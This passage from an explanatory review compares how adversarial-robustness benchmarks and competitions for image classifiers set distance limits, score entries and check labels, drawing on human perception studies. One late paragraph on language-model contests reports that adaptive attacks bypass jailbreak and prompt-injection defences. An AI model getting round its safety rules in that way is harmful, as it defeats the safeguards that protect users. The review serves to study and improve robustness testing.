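Robustness from L∞ training carried over to L2. The two L∞-trained models that did best at 8/255 also scored about 70% at the L2 budget, level with one of the four L2-trained models. It carried over much less to L1, where the twelve L∞-trained models scored between 0% and 15.4%, compared with 27.1% to 43.6% for the four L2-trained models. An L∞ leaderboard is therefore a reasonable guide to L2 robustness among these models, at least up to a distance of 0.5, but a very poor guide to L1 robustness.

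These models differ in size, architecture, training data and the attacks used to train them. The closest comparison is between the two ResNet-18 models, which share a basic 18-layer design and come from the same paper by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. The L2-trained model was 13.4 points worse than the L∞-trained one under L∞, but 11.8 points better under L2 and 39.2 points better under L1. The L∞ leaderboard would show only the 13.4-point loss. For both models, AutoAttack gave nearly the same results, and the differences are too large to be explained by the choice of 1,000 images.

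Even this pair may not isolate the effect of the metric. RobustBench lists two L∞-trained ResNet-18 models from the paper, one that used extra data and one that used artificially generated images, but only one L2-trained model, which used generated images. Scionis and colleagues don't say which L∞ model they tested. If it was the one with extra data, the difference in training data could explain some of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain 39 points under L1, since all the other L∞-trained models also did badly there.

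Two L∞-trained networks from Gowal and colleagues' paper also rank differently across metrics. Their L∞ scores, 66.7% and 58.5%, match those of the largest and smallest networks from that paper on RobustBench, so the first is apparently the larger. It scored lower than the smaller network under L2 (62.7% against 65.6%) and L1 (7.8% against 11.7%). These two gaps are small, and larger networks don't always lose robustness in this way, but an L∞ leaderboard would have placed the larger network about eight points ahead.

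### The ImageNet models

On ImageNet, rankings in different metrics agreed much better. Three models by Singh and colleagues took the top three places under both L∞ and L2, and all three were in the top four under L1 and L0. One of them scored 51.3% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, 31.3% at an L2 budget of 3 and 40.7% at an L1 budget of 40. Its designers had trained it only against L∞, so L∞ training doesn't always leave a model weak under other metrics.

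A good L∞ score was not enough to predict an ImageNet model's accuracy under other metrics. Debenedetti and colleagues' model and Chen and Lee's model scored almost the same under L∞ attacks, at 46.1% and 45.3%. Under L2 attacks they scored 25.6% and 4.8%, and under L1 attacks 36.1% and 8.1%. An L∞ leaderboard would show them as nearly equal, although the first is several times as accurate under L1 and L2 attacks.

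The difference may come from architecture. According to RobustBench's lists, the five models that did worst under L1, scoring between 1.9% and 8.1%, are all ResNets or wider versions of them. The five that did best, scoring between 32.0% and 40.7%, use newer designs, such as transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and relate the patches to one another. Training methods also changed with the newer architectures, and Scionis and colleagues did not test architecture and training separately.

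The pool also has no ImageNet model trained against L1 or L2 attacks. Singh and colleagues' models lead the other L∞-trained models in the other metrics, but a model trained for one of those metrics might do much better. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained models fell in the rankings partly because such specialists overtook them. The closer agreement on ImageNet may therefore reflect which models Scionis and colleagues could include as well as real progress in the defences.

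### Changes that a p-norm does not describe well

Good results in all four p-norms would still not show that a model can handle every small change to a picture. In an example included with RobustBench's own software, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest artificial fog, while three L∞-trained networks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The fog was the same for every model and was not adjusted to cause errors, so the ordinary network did better here without an attacker being involved.

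Adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over all types and strengths of corruption. The ordinary network scored 73.5%, a much larger L∞-trained network scored 82.8%, and an L2-trained network with the same architecture as the L∞-trained one scored 88.2%. The choice of training metric therefore matters here too, though an average can hide a severe weakness to one kind of change.

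*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) examines whether training against one type of change to an image protects against others. The clearest failure was adversarial training against elastic deformation, which bends an image as if it were printed on rubber. This training often gave little protection against other types of change and sometimes made a network less robust to them. The paper recommends testing several types over a wide range of sizes, because a test at one size can mislead about how well protection carries over.

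In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks not used in a defence's training, and designed four new attacks for it. They found that the defences they tested gave little protection against these attacks, and concluded that L∞ tests give a narrow picture of robustness. Their approach is almost the reverse of RobustBench's and a better test of whether a model is robust in general, since a real attacker has no reason to use the attack from training.

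*MultiRobustBench* (2023) turned tests of this kind into a leaderboard. It covers 16 defended models and nine types of attack, including p-norm attacks and spatial and colour changes, each at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. Some defences improved average accuracy across the attacks, but every model did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

Averages and worst cases can give different impressions because an attacker doesn't pick attacks at random. If a model resists eight types of attack perfectly and always fails against the ninth, its average is 89%, but an attacker who finds the ninth will succeed every time. Croce and colleagues list the use of averages among the faults of the earlier DEEPSEC benchmark.

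The worst-case result is striking because a model that always gives the same label matches random guessing under any attack when the classes are equally common. But the result depends heavily on the strongest settings. If some of the 180 attacks change an image so much that people would no longer recognise it, failing against them is little evidence of a weak defence. Croce and colleagues also mention that DEEPSEC used excessively large changes. The usefulness of a worst-case score over many types of attack therefore depends on how well the limit on each type is chosen.

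## Whether the metrics match what people see

A relaxed attack counts against a defence only if the original label is still correct after the change. For a picture, the correct label is what people see in it, and p-norms are a poor guide to that. People have given digits a new label after changes that the MNIST challenge would have allowed, while small rotations that leave a picture easy to recognise measure as very large changes in every common metric.

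### Distances between different digits

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for pairs of MNIST images that are close together but show different digits. He left out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair in L1 was a 7 and a 9, 19.9 apart in L1 and 3.21 in L2. Shifting every pixel by 0.3, which leaves a digit legible, is a much larger change in both metrics, so an L1 or L2 limit wide enough to allow it would also let an attacker replace the 7 with the 9. The elastic-net images behind the 94.5% success rate also differed from their originals by more, on average, than this 7 and 9 differ from each other, so we can't tell from the distances alone whether they still show the same digits.

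The 7 and the 9 differ by almost 1 in at least one pixel, so an L∞ limit of 0.3 rules out the swap. This is probably the best argument for L∞ on MNIST, because the limit allows changes that are large in the other metrics but stops an attacker from replacing one digit with another. Goodfellow adds that noise spread over the whole image is an example that suits L∞, and that L0 and L1 can do better in other cases. The single white speck is one of those cases.

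### What people call the altered images

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that a limit can be too narrow, excluding altered images that look the same to people, or too wide, admitting images that look different. Its evidence that limits can be too narrow comes from earlier work on small rotations and shifts. In two pictures altered this way, a dog and a horse are still plainly recognisable, but networks classified them as a cat and a truck. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture had changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.8, more than thirty times RobustBench's limit for images of that size.

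Three online studies with 399 participants in the United States tested whether limits are also too wide. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool only the Madry Lab's MNIST or CIFAR-10 network, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

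| Metric and dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 pixels on average. People's accuracy on them was 3%, below the 10% expected from random guessing, so people were seeing other digits. They were also confident in their answers (4.19 on average). Confidence fell to about 3 on the misleading CIFAR-10 images, so many of those had probably become hard to recognise without turning into anything else.

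The study's CIFAR-10 limits were larger than RobustBench's. The L2 limit of 6 was twelve times as large, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 was about three times as large. The results show the danger of enlarging the usual limits. At 0.1 in L∞, people's accuracy fell by 12 points even on images altered only to fool the network, and a contest would have counted some of those images as successful attacks. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might not be misled at lower limits, so the study doesn't show that the usual ones are too wide.

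For MNIST, the study gives a rough idea of which L0 attacks need checking. A person who chooses the pixels well can turn one digit into another by changing about 35 of them. Changing four pixels was enough to fool the challenge network on half of the images. Because four is far fewer than 35, most of those digits presumably kept their labels, although the study didn't test changes that small.

### When people first notice a change

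In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked when a change becomes noticeable. They had surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used p-norms for attacks, about half of them because earlier papers had done so.

Sixty-eight workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk received $5 each to view photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each key press made a change to the photograph slightly stronger, and participants stopped when they could just see a difference. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which a picture suddenly became very noisy. The analysis covers only the 42 workers who passed all four checks.

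The design makes it possible to test every p-norm above L0 at once. If a change moves s values by the same amount a, its size is

a · s^(1/p).

Two changes that move the same number of values by the same amount, a, have the same p-norm for every p. If any p-norm matched perception, people would notice both changes at the same a. In a picture of a cat, the experimenters changed 288 red values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. The median a at which people noticed the change was 62 when the values were scattered over the picture, but 37 when they were around the eyes.

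In the panda picture, people noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 and a change to the whole picture at 9.5, although the whole-picture change is larger in every p-norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal. L0 fails because it ignores how strongly each pixel changes. Of the measures they tried, the p-norm with p = 3 came closest to people's judgements, but it still varied a lot from one type of change to another.

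These results rule out using a p-norm as an exact measure of visibility, but a visible change, such as discolouring a cat's eyes, doesn't necessarily change the correct label. The study therefore matters most where an attacker has to escape notice, and much less for a contest judged only on whether the classifier was wrong. The test was strict even for attacks that must escape notice, because participants could go back to the original picture, which a real inspector may never have seen.

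### Replacing p-norms with perceptual distances

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. It can be high for images that look different to people and low for images that look alike. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it. The SSIM between the slightly transformed horse and the original was 0.36.

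Sen and colleagues found that neither SSIM nor earth mover's distance matched what their participants noticed. Earth mover's distance measures how much brightness has to move to turn one image's distribution of values into the other's. They also measured network distance, which compares the output of a neural network's last hidden layer for the two images. On the macaw image, the median network distance at which people noticed a change was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a PGD attack. They had computed the PGD attack against that same network, so it probably changed the network's internal output far more than it changed the picture. A contest that used this kind of distance to set its limit could reject attack images that people can barely tell from the originals.

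Combining several limits helps with only one of the two faults. If a contest accepts images that meet any one of an L∞ limit, an L2 limit and a rotation limit, it accepts more harmless changes, but also every label-changing image that any of the limits allows. If it requires images to meet all three limits, it excludes every harmless image that any of them excludes. A union score accepts images that meet any of the limits, so adding attack families makes label checks more necessary.

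### Changing the label inside the limit

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for images with the opposite error, where a digit changes for people but the network keeps its old answer. They made such images for L0 as follows:

1. Rotate, shift, shear and resize training images of other digits, and find the one that differs from the original in the fewest pixels.
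2. Mark the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and group them into clusters.
3. Copy different combinations of clusters onto the original. Changing the left side of an 8, for example, can leave a 3.
4. Keep the combination that a generative network rates as the most plausible.

This changed 25.9 pixels on average. The simpler L∞ version moves each pixel by up to 0.3 towards an image of another digit. Neither method uses the network under test.

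Forty people then labelled the results. All of them gave the correct label for 98 of 100 unaltered digits. At least 70% agreed on a new label for 48 of the 100 L0 images and on the old label for 34, with no consensus on the other 18. For the L∞ images, they agreed on a new label in 14 cases and on the old one in 74. The paper's summary gives success rates of 55% and 21%, apparently because it counts the most common answer even when fewer than 70% chose it.

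The next table covers only the images that people relabelled, and shows how often each network predicted the new label. When a network did not, it always predicted the original label.

| Network | About 25 pixels changed | L∞ change of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 54% | 0% |
| ABS | 58% | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% |
| Trained against L∞ | 56% | 0% |
| Trained against L2 | 27% | 5% |
| Sparse L0 defence | 38% | 0% |

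Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that robust networks are more prone to this error than undefended ones. Their L∞ results don't support that, because the undefended network was wrong on every image too. The L0 results are mixed, with ABS slightly ahead of the undefended network, and come from only about 55 images.

The 2020 follow-up by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues makes a better case. In it, the undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the relabelled images at an L∞ limit of 0.3, and at 0.4 it agreed with them much more often than either version of ABS did. The follow-up also broke networks with certificates by changing a digit's correct label inside the region where a proof guarantees a constant answer, which makes the guaranteed answer wrong.

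Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 shows how robustness can cause the error. If someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes with pixel values below 0.5, people see the 4, but rounding removes the strokes, so the network receives the same image as before.

### Too narrow and too wide at once

Jacobsen and colleagues altered an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry in two ways. One change was almost invisible and had an L2 size of 24.3. The other removed the ball and had an L2 size of 23.2. A limit of 24 would reject the almost invisible change and accept the removal. Both changes are much larger than the usual ImageNet budget of 3, so the example shows a problem with the metric more than with any actual leaderboard.

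No choice of budget can make a p-norm match what people see, because the norm treats every pixel alike, whether it belongs to the background or to the gap that separates a 3 from an 8. Raising or lowering the budget therefore admits or excludes harmless changes and label-changing ones together. On MNIST, an L∞ limit of 0.3 excludes harmless changes such as a white speck or a small rotation, but allows faint strokes that complete another digit.

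The two faults also distort scores differently. A limit that is too narrow hides real errors, so a defence looks stronger than it is. A limit that is too wide lets an attack change the digit itself, and the contest then marks a classifier wrong if it changes its answer to match and right if it keeps the original label.

This second effect may be large enough to matter in the MNIST challenge, which scored every altered image by its original label. Jacobsen and colleagues' participants agreed on a new label for 14 of 100 digits after changes of at most 0.3. A classifier that always agreed with them could therefore have scored at most 86% against these images, or 79% by the looser count. The challenge network scored 88%. With only 100 images, the margin of error is about seven points, which is too wide to show that the network outscored such a classifier. Still, a few extra points near the top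 of such a leaderboard may not reflect better digit recognition.

### Label checks in a current benchmark

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success before and after a label check, which shows how much the check matters. The benchmark, released in October 2026, covers decision models, which choose an option, judge a statement or give a score instead of writing text. The text attacks misspell or replace words, rewrite sentences or alter sensor readings. Lan and colleagues made 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 questions by attacking one model, Jev, then tried them on five others.

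For the check, two outside language models answered each altered question without seeing the reference answer. The altered version passed only if both gave the reference answer. The table shows how often at least one altered version caused an error, as a share of the questions each model had originally answered correctly.

| Model | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
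| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |

The check removed between two fifths and three quarters of the attacks' apparent successes and changed the rankings of both models and attacks. Bosun looked like the most robust model before the check but was the second weakest after it. TextFooler, which replaces words, fooled Jev on 80.8% of questions about a robot arm before the check, and DeepWordBug, which misspells words, fooled it on 48.7%. After the check, the figures were 3.8% and 33.3%.

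Image attacks with a tight limit lost a smaller share of their successes to the check. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, success rates against the three models that Lan and colleagues had used to compute the attack fell from 72–83% to 56–65% once successes that failed the check were excluded. Blur had no such limit, and its success rate against one of those models, Imajev-4B, fell from 40.0% to 14.8%. A p-norm limit therefore helps somewhat to preserve labels, but even at 8/255 about a fifth of the successes failed the check.

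The checked figures also contain errors. If an altered question keeps its answer but fools one of the checking models, the check throws out a real success. This is most likely with attacks that work on many models, which are the most important for a benchmark to count. The checking models may also recover an answer that people couldn't. For the smaller final set, people reviewed every text edit except those to sensor readings, and checked that common distortions such as blur left the images readable. The percentages above predate that review.

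### What a contest has to verify

To count a relaxed attack as a success, a contest must establish that people give the original image its recorded label, that other people who haven't seen the original give the altered image the same label, and that the classifier gives the altered image a different one. It also needs a rule, set in advance, for images on which people disagree. This rule matters because in Jacobsen and colleagues' L0 results, 18 of 100 images had no clear label, and the success rate was 48% or 55% depending on the counting method.

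The panel should also label unaltered images. In Sharif and colleagues' study, people's labels matched the recorded ones for only 91% to 93% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so 90% agreement on altered images would not indicate that the alterations had made them harder to recognise.

Human labels are cheap individually, but every attack produces new images, so each competition entry needs its own labels. Sharif and colleagues paid each participant $1 for 25 labels, or 4 cents a label, and collected about 12 labels per image. At that rate, checking all 10,000 images in one MNIST challenge entry would cost about $4,800 before platform fees, and checking a random sample of 500 would cost about $240. An automated benchmark that runs several attacks on dozens of models would need new human labels for each combination, which is presumably why Lan and colleagues used language models for most of their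 checking.

A panel can also give misleading answers. Participants who must choose one of ten labels will guess when an image is unreadable, and some guesses will be right, so the form needs an "unclear" option or at least a confidence rating. Careless workers add noise, and Sen and colleagues had to exclude 26 of their 68 workers. People can also agree on an image's label and still notice that the image was changed, so if the threat model requires stealth, a separate test is needed to check whether they notice.

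The panel has to see a sample of the failed attacks as well as the successful ones. To save money, a contest might send the panel only the images on which the classifier changed its answer. The panel would then catch false successes, but it would miss digits that had become something else while the classifier kept its old label, and the contest would wrongly count those as robust.

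## What happened in competitions with other rules

Organisers of other contests have changed the distance limit, the attacker's access or the scoring formula, and often all three. Four image competitions announced between 2017 and 2021 show how entrants responded, although one apparently never continued beyond its warm-up stage.

| Contest | What the attacker could change | Access to the models | What decided the result |
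|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | Each colour value by at most 4 to 16 out of 255 | None | Average accuracy over all submitted attacks |
| NeurIPS 2018 | Anything, but smaller L2 changes scored better | Labels for up to 1,000 queries per image | Median L2 distance |
| Unrestricted Adversarial Examples (2018) | Anything, with no original image | Full | A single confident error |
| CVPR 2021 | Anything that kept the image's meaning | None | Successful attacks, weighted by human marks for quality |

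### NIPS 2017: average accuracy under an L∞ limit

Google Brain ran the 2017 contest at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that the final round had 107 defences, 91 non-targeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret photographs, then ran every defence on the altered versions. For each batch of 100 photographs, they picked an L∞ limit at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and adjusted any image that exceeded the limit to bring it back within it. The attacks couldn't query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer, as in the black-box part of the MNIST challenge.

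A defence earned one point for each altered image it classified correctly:

score(d) = average over attacks a and images x of [ d(a(x)) = y ],

where the bracket equals 1 if defence d gives the correct label y, and 0 otherwise. Unlike robust accuracy, this average gives a weak attack as much weight as a strong one. The published point totals imply that 145 attacks counted, so an attack that fooled a defence on every image cost it only 0.7 percentage points.

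After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy under the one attack that did it the most damage.

| Place | Team | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
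| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The attack that cut the winning defence's accuracy to 11.8% lowered that defence's score by only about 0.6 points. The defence that did best against its worst attack came 24th. Even these worst-case figures overstate the defences' robustness, because each comes from using one attack on all the images, while a real attacker could choose a different attack for each image.

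The baseline's 1.9% is probably due to its being a publicly available network, which several leading teams used as one of the networks on which they computed their attacks. For those teams it was in effect a white-box target, while the other defences were secret.

TSAIL won with a denoising network that estimates the adversarial noise in an image and subtracts it before classification. The team trained it to minimise

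‖ f(D(x′)) − f(x) ‖₁,

where x is the original image, x′ the attacked one, D(x′) the cleaned one, and f the classifier's output at one of its last layers. The denoiser therefore learns to restore what the classifier computes, which matters more than restoring every pixel. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained its entry on 14 kinds of attack, all at 16/255, the contest's largest limit. Most were iterative attacks computed on many networks at once, which is also how TSAIL won both attack tracks. The team had prepared its defence for the contest's metric, its largest budget and the kind of attack it was likely to meet.

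The runner-up, iyswim, resized each image by a random amount, added a border of random width and averaged the classifier's predictions over 30 such versions. The team reported that even attackers who knew about these steps couldn't break the defence completely.

Neither defence worked well against attackers with full access. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) found that TSAIL's type of denoiser was not robust. *CAAD 2018* (2018) reached the same conclusion about random resizing and treated the contest results as evidence of robustness only to the transfer attacks that existed at the time. Transfer attacks soon improved, and the best one in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) fooled eight leading defences 82% of the time on average, although it was computed only on four ordinarily trained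 networks.

These failures occur even when the metric stays the same. The contest overrated its winners mainly because attackers had no access to the defences and because the formula averaged over attacks. Kurakin and colleagues warned that adversarial training tends to overfit to the set of changes used in training, and that a network trained inside an L∞ cube may not resist large changes to background pixels. The contest couldn't test this because every attack had to stay inside the cube.

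Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, used the contest's photographs to test a defence that sharpens images before an attacker gets to them. They used L∞ limits from 4/255 to 16/255, the same range as in the 2017 contest, and attacked only by transfer. They report that sharpening lowered the success rate of non-targeted attacks by 12.7% on average. Like the original scores, this result does not cover other metrics or direct attacks on the model.

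### NeurIPS 2018: median distance without a fixed limit

The following year's contest had no fixed distance limit. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) thought it much easier to resist attacks not designed for a particular model than attacks tailored to one. They therefore let each attack submit up to 1,000 altered versions of an image to a model and receive the model's label for each. The images were 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes.

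Each model faced the five best attacks submitted so far:

score(m) = median over images x of [ min over attacks a of ‖a(x, m) − x‖₂ ].

For models, a higher score was better. An attack's score was the median distance it needed between the original and altered images, taken across all images and the five best models, so a lower score was better. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track* (2018) explains that the distance was zero if a model got the unaltered image wrong. If an attack failed, the organisers used the distance from the original image to a plain grey one.

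Unlike the 2017 score, this formula takes the most damaging attack for each image, so weak attacks can't raise a model's score, and it gives designers no fixed limit to train for. But a median doesn't reflect how badly a model does on almost half of the images. Suppose model A gets 40% of unaltered images wrong and is fooled on the rest by a change of size 2, while model B gets every unaltered image right and is fooled on each by a change of size 1.5. Model A wins because its median is 2 and model B's is 1.5.

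The contest still limited attacks, but by the number of queries instead of distance. An attack with access only to labels needs many queries to find a small change, so the measured distances may have been well above the minimal ones. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that which of two defences ranks higher can depend on the number of attack iterations as well as the distance budget, and recommended comparing whole robustness curves.

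*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the winning model, which was trained with a variant of adversarial training. It reports that the model beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance, although the contest ranked models by the median. Rony and Hafemann trained the third-placed model against an L2 attack they had developed (*NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge*). They also won the track for untargeted attacks. At least one leading team had therefore trained for the contest's metric, as TSAIL had for L∞ the year before.

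*Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the second-placed targeted attack, reports from personal correspondence that most of the winning models used ensemble adversarial training. This method trains a network on attacks computed against several other networks. Denoisers were "notably absent", although one had won in 2017.

Queries may have discouraged entrants from using denoisers, but there are other possible explanations. Researchers had already broken TSAIL's type of denoiser before the 2018 contest opened, so entrants had reason to avoid it under any rules. The organisers also required a model to give the same answer every time for the same image, which ruled out the random resizing defence that had come second in 2017.

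The ban on random answers probably made the scores more reliable. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found that defences based on randomness resisted query-based attacks quite well, and argued that their changing answers made it hard for an attack to tell which direction to search. Without the ban, such a defence could have scored well in 2018 even if adversarial examples lay close to every image.

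The same benchmark offers some support for the winning approach, though it was not a retest of the contest entries. The most robust defences in it were adversarially trained with PGD, and models trained against L∞ attacks also resisted L2 attacks well.

### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with neither a distance limit nor an original image. The attacker could submit any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle. A classifier could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It lost if

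every judge saw one of the two in the picture and the classifier answered with the other.

One such picture was enough to break a defence. Attackers would get the defence's code and weights, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

At least three people had to be certain of each picture's label. The bird or bicycle had to be real, fully visible and at least half the size of the picture. If anyone was unsure, the organisers would reject the picture. Defenders could appeal against a label, and the organisers would recheck every rejected picture before awarding the main prize. Each team could submit at most ten attacks a day, which kept down the cost of human labels.

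A defence could abstain on any attacked picture. On a separate set of ordinary pictures, it had to answer at least 80% of the time and get all of those answers right. This rule suits systems that can ask a person for help when they are unsure. It is less informative about systems that must act at once, because a defence could win by refusing to classify anything unusual.

The pass-or-fail result is a demanding test of whether a defence has any weakness, but it can't rank defences that fail. A defence with one rare error and a defence with thousands would both lose. Because the contest excludes unclear pictures, it also wouldn't test defences on a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car, even if most people would recognise it.

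Brown and colleagues estimated how few images an L∞ contest covers to support their case. They calculated that even with a limit of 16 out of 255 around each of 40,152 ImageNet test images, the allowed images make up at most one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴ of all possible images. Their formula gives a far smaller share, about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Neither figure is a strong argument, since almost all possible images are meaningless noise with no correct label. Their better argument is that a defence against small changes to every pixel doesn't protect against a small rotation.

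Before the contest proper, they planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two changed pixels and used only the model's outputs, and one rotated and shifted the image. Brown and colleagues expected many defences to fit these attacks without being robust, and they built one to prove it:

1. Add a little random noise to the image before classifying it.
2. Report a score of exactly 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the other.

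The noise and rounding stopped both pixel attacks completely. The Boundary Attack fails because the noise moves the boundary between the two labels slightly each time. The other attack estimates a gradient from small differences in the scores, which the rounding removes. Neither step makes the classifier any better at telling birds from bicycles, and neither stopped the rotation attack, which simply tries many angles and shifts.

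The main contest apparently never began. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), describes the warm-up as under way and says the contest will follow once someone has conclusively solved the warm-up attacks. In the warm-up, one of Google Brain's own networks scored 98.8% on its best test and 2.5% on its worst. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, its entry in the open-source project directory Good First Issue. With no winner to examine, nobody knows whether the contest's rules would have worked in practice.

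### CVPR 2021: image quality as part of the score

The contest at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, ranked attacks instead of defences. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes its aim as encouraging attacks that make large, visible changes to an image without affecting what people recognise in it. The targets were ordinary image classifiers with light preprocessing, such as blurring, so the results don't show which defences are robust.

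In the first two stages a computer scored each entry:

score = 100 · S · √(1 − F/200) · √(1 − 2(P − 0.2)).

S is the attack success rate. F is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of the altered images with those of the originals. The organisers capped F at 200. P is LPIPS, a perceptual distance between two images based on the features a neural network computes for them. The organisers set any P below 0.2 to 0.2 and any P above 0.7 to 0.7, so an attack lost no points for a perceptual distance of up to 0.2 and scored zero at 0.7 or above. They added P mainly to stop entrants from submitting unrelated pictures found online.

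In the final stage people did the scoring:

score = sum over successful images of [ m · q/5 ].

Here m is 1 if most of five annotators thought the image had kept its meaning, and 0 otherwise. The quality mark q is the average of five ratings from 1 to 5. On the published scale, 1 is the best rating, which would reward the worst-looking images, so the organisers presumably reversed the scale when they calculated scores.

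Quality had a large effect on the result. The fourth-placed team fooled the models on 95.5% of the final images, while the winner's published figures imply a success rate of about 78%. The winner scored 2,210 points and the fourth-placed team 1,816, because the winner's successful images averaged 2.85 out of 5 for quality, compared with about 1.9 for the fourth-placed team's. These averages count an image as zero if its meaning changed. The fifth-placed team had almost the same success rate as the winner but averaged about 2.3 for quality, and scored 1,805.

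The organisers also attribute the second-placed team's 2,114 points to good visual quality, but this is harder to reconcile with the figures. According to the winner, the next-best average for visual quality was 2.3. If the second-placed team averaged 2.3 or less, it must have fooled the models on at least about 92% of the images, so its success rate probably mattered at least as much as visual quality.

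Three of the top five teams still used L∞ attacks even though the rules set no distance limit. The winning team looked for the smallest L∞ change that worked by trying limits of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 out of 255 in turn, stopping when a separate group of networks gave the correct label a probability below 1%. The fourth-placed team tried many kinds of attack in the first stage and chose L∞ noise because it got the best computer score. The fifth-placed team also kept to an L∞ limit. The runner-up mainly changed fine detail, which people notice less, and the third-placed team included LPIPS in the quantity its attack minimised.

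The scoring formula explains much of this. Automated scoring penalised distance from the original image, and annotators, who saw the two images side by side, gave top marks when they looked basically the same. A clean but obvious change of colour would have lost marks under both measures, although the organisers said they wanted this kind of attack. The title of the winning team's fuller account, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), reflects the preference for small changes.

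### Outcome rules and adaptive attackers in language-model contests

Distance is even less useful when the attacker writes text to a language model, because there is often no original message to measure from. HackAPrompt, a global competition, and Tensor Trust, an online game, instead count an attack as successful if the model gives a response that the rules define as a breach, however long or strange the attacker's message is.

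Under an outcome rule, the organisers have to check whether the response is a breach instead of checking labels. This is easy if the breach is one exact phrase, but much harder if it is harmful advice, which a person or another model has to judge. Mistakes in that judgement can distort the scores, just as mistakes in checking labels can.

Even a contest that judges outcomes well can use a fixed list of attacks, and a designer can then block those attacks without making the model harder to fool in other ways. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to the defence, bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and a prompt injection inserts unwanted instructions into text that the model processes.

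Image researchers had encountered the same problem when Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Kurakin and colleagues gave a similar reason for holding the 2017 contest. They argued that attacks prepared in advance by a defence's own designers don't test it sufficiently. Independent entrants provide a better test, but in 2017 they had to attack without seeing the defences.

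### Why no contest isolates the effect of its rule

Between 2017 and 2018, the metric, the attacker's access, the scoring formula and the images all changed, and the organisers banned random answers. Entrants also had another year to read about broken defences. Any of these changes could explain why adversarial training replaced denoisers among the winners. The 2021 contest ranked attacks on mostly undefended models, so its results can't show which change was responsible. Language-model contests differ from all of these in their task as well as their rules.

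The worst-case column from 2017 is the closest to a controlled comparison, because it changes only the scoring formula and keeps the same entries and images. Scoring by the worst attack would have moved the 24th-placed defence to first. But teams had built their defences to do well on average, and might have submitted quite different ones if they had known that a single attack could decide their rank.

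That comparison is also about the formula, not the metric. To measure the effect of the L∞ limit, the organisers would have had to attack the same entries again under other metrics with the same access, much as Scionis and colleagues later did with published models.

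## Choosing a fairer scoring rule

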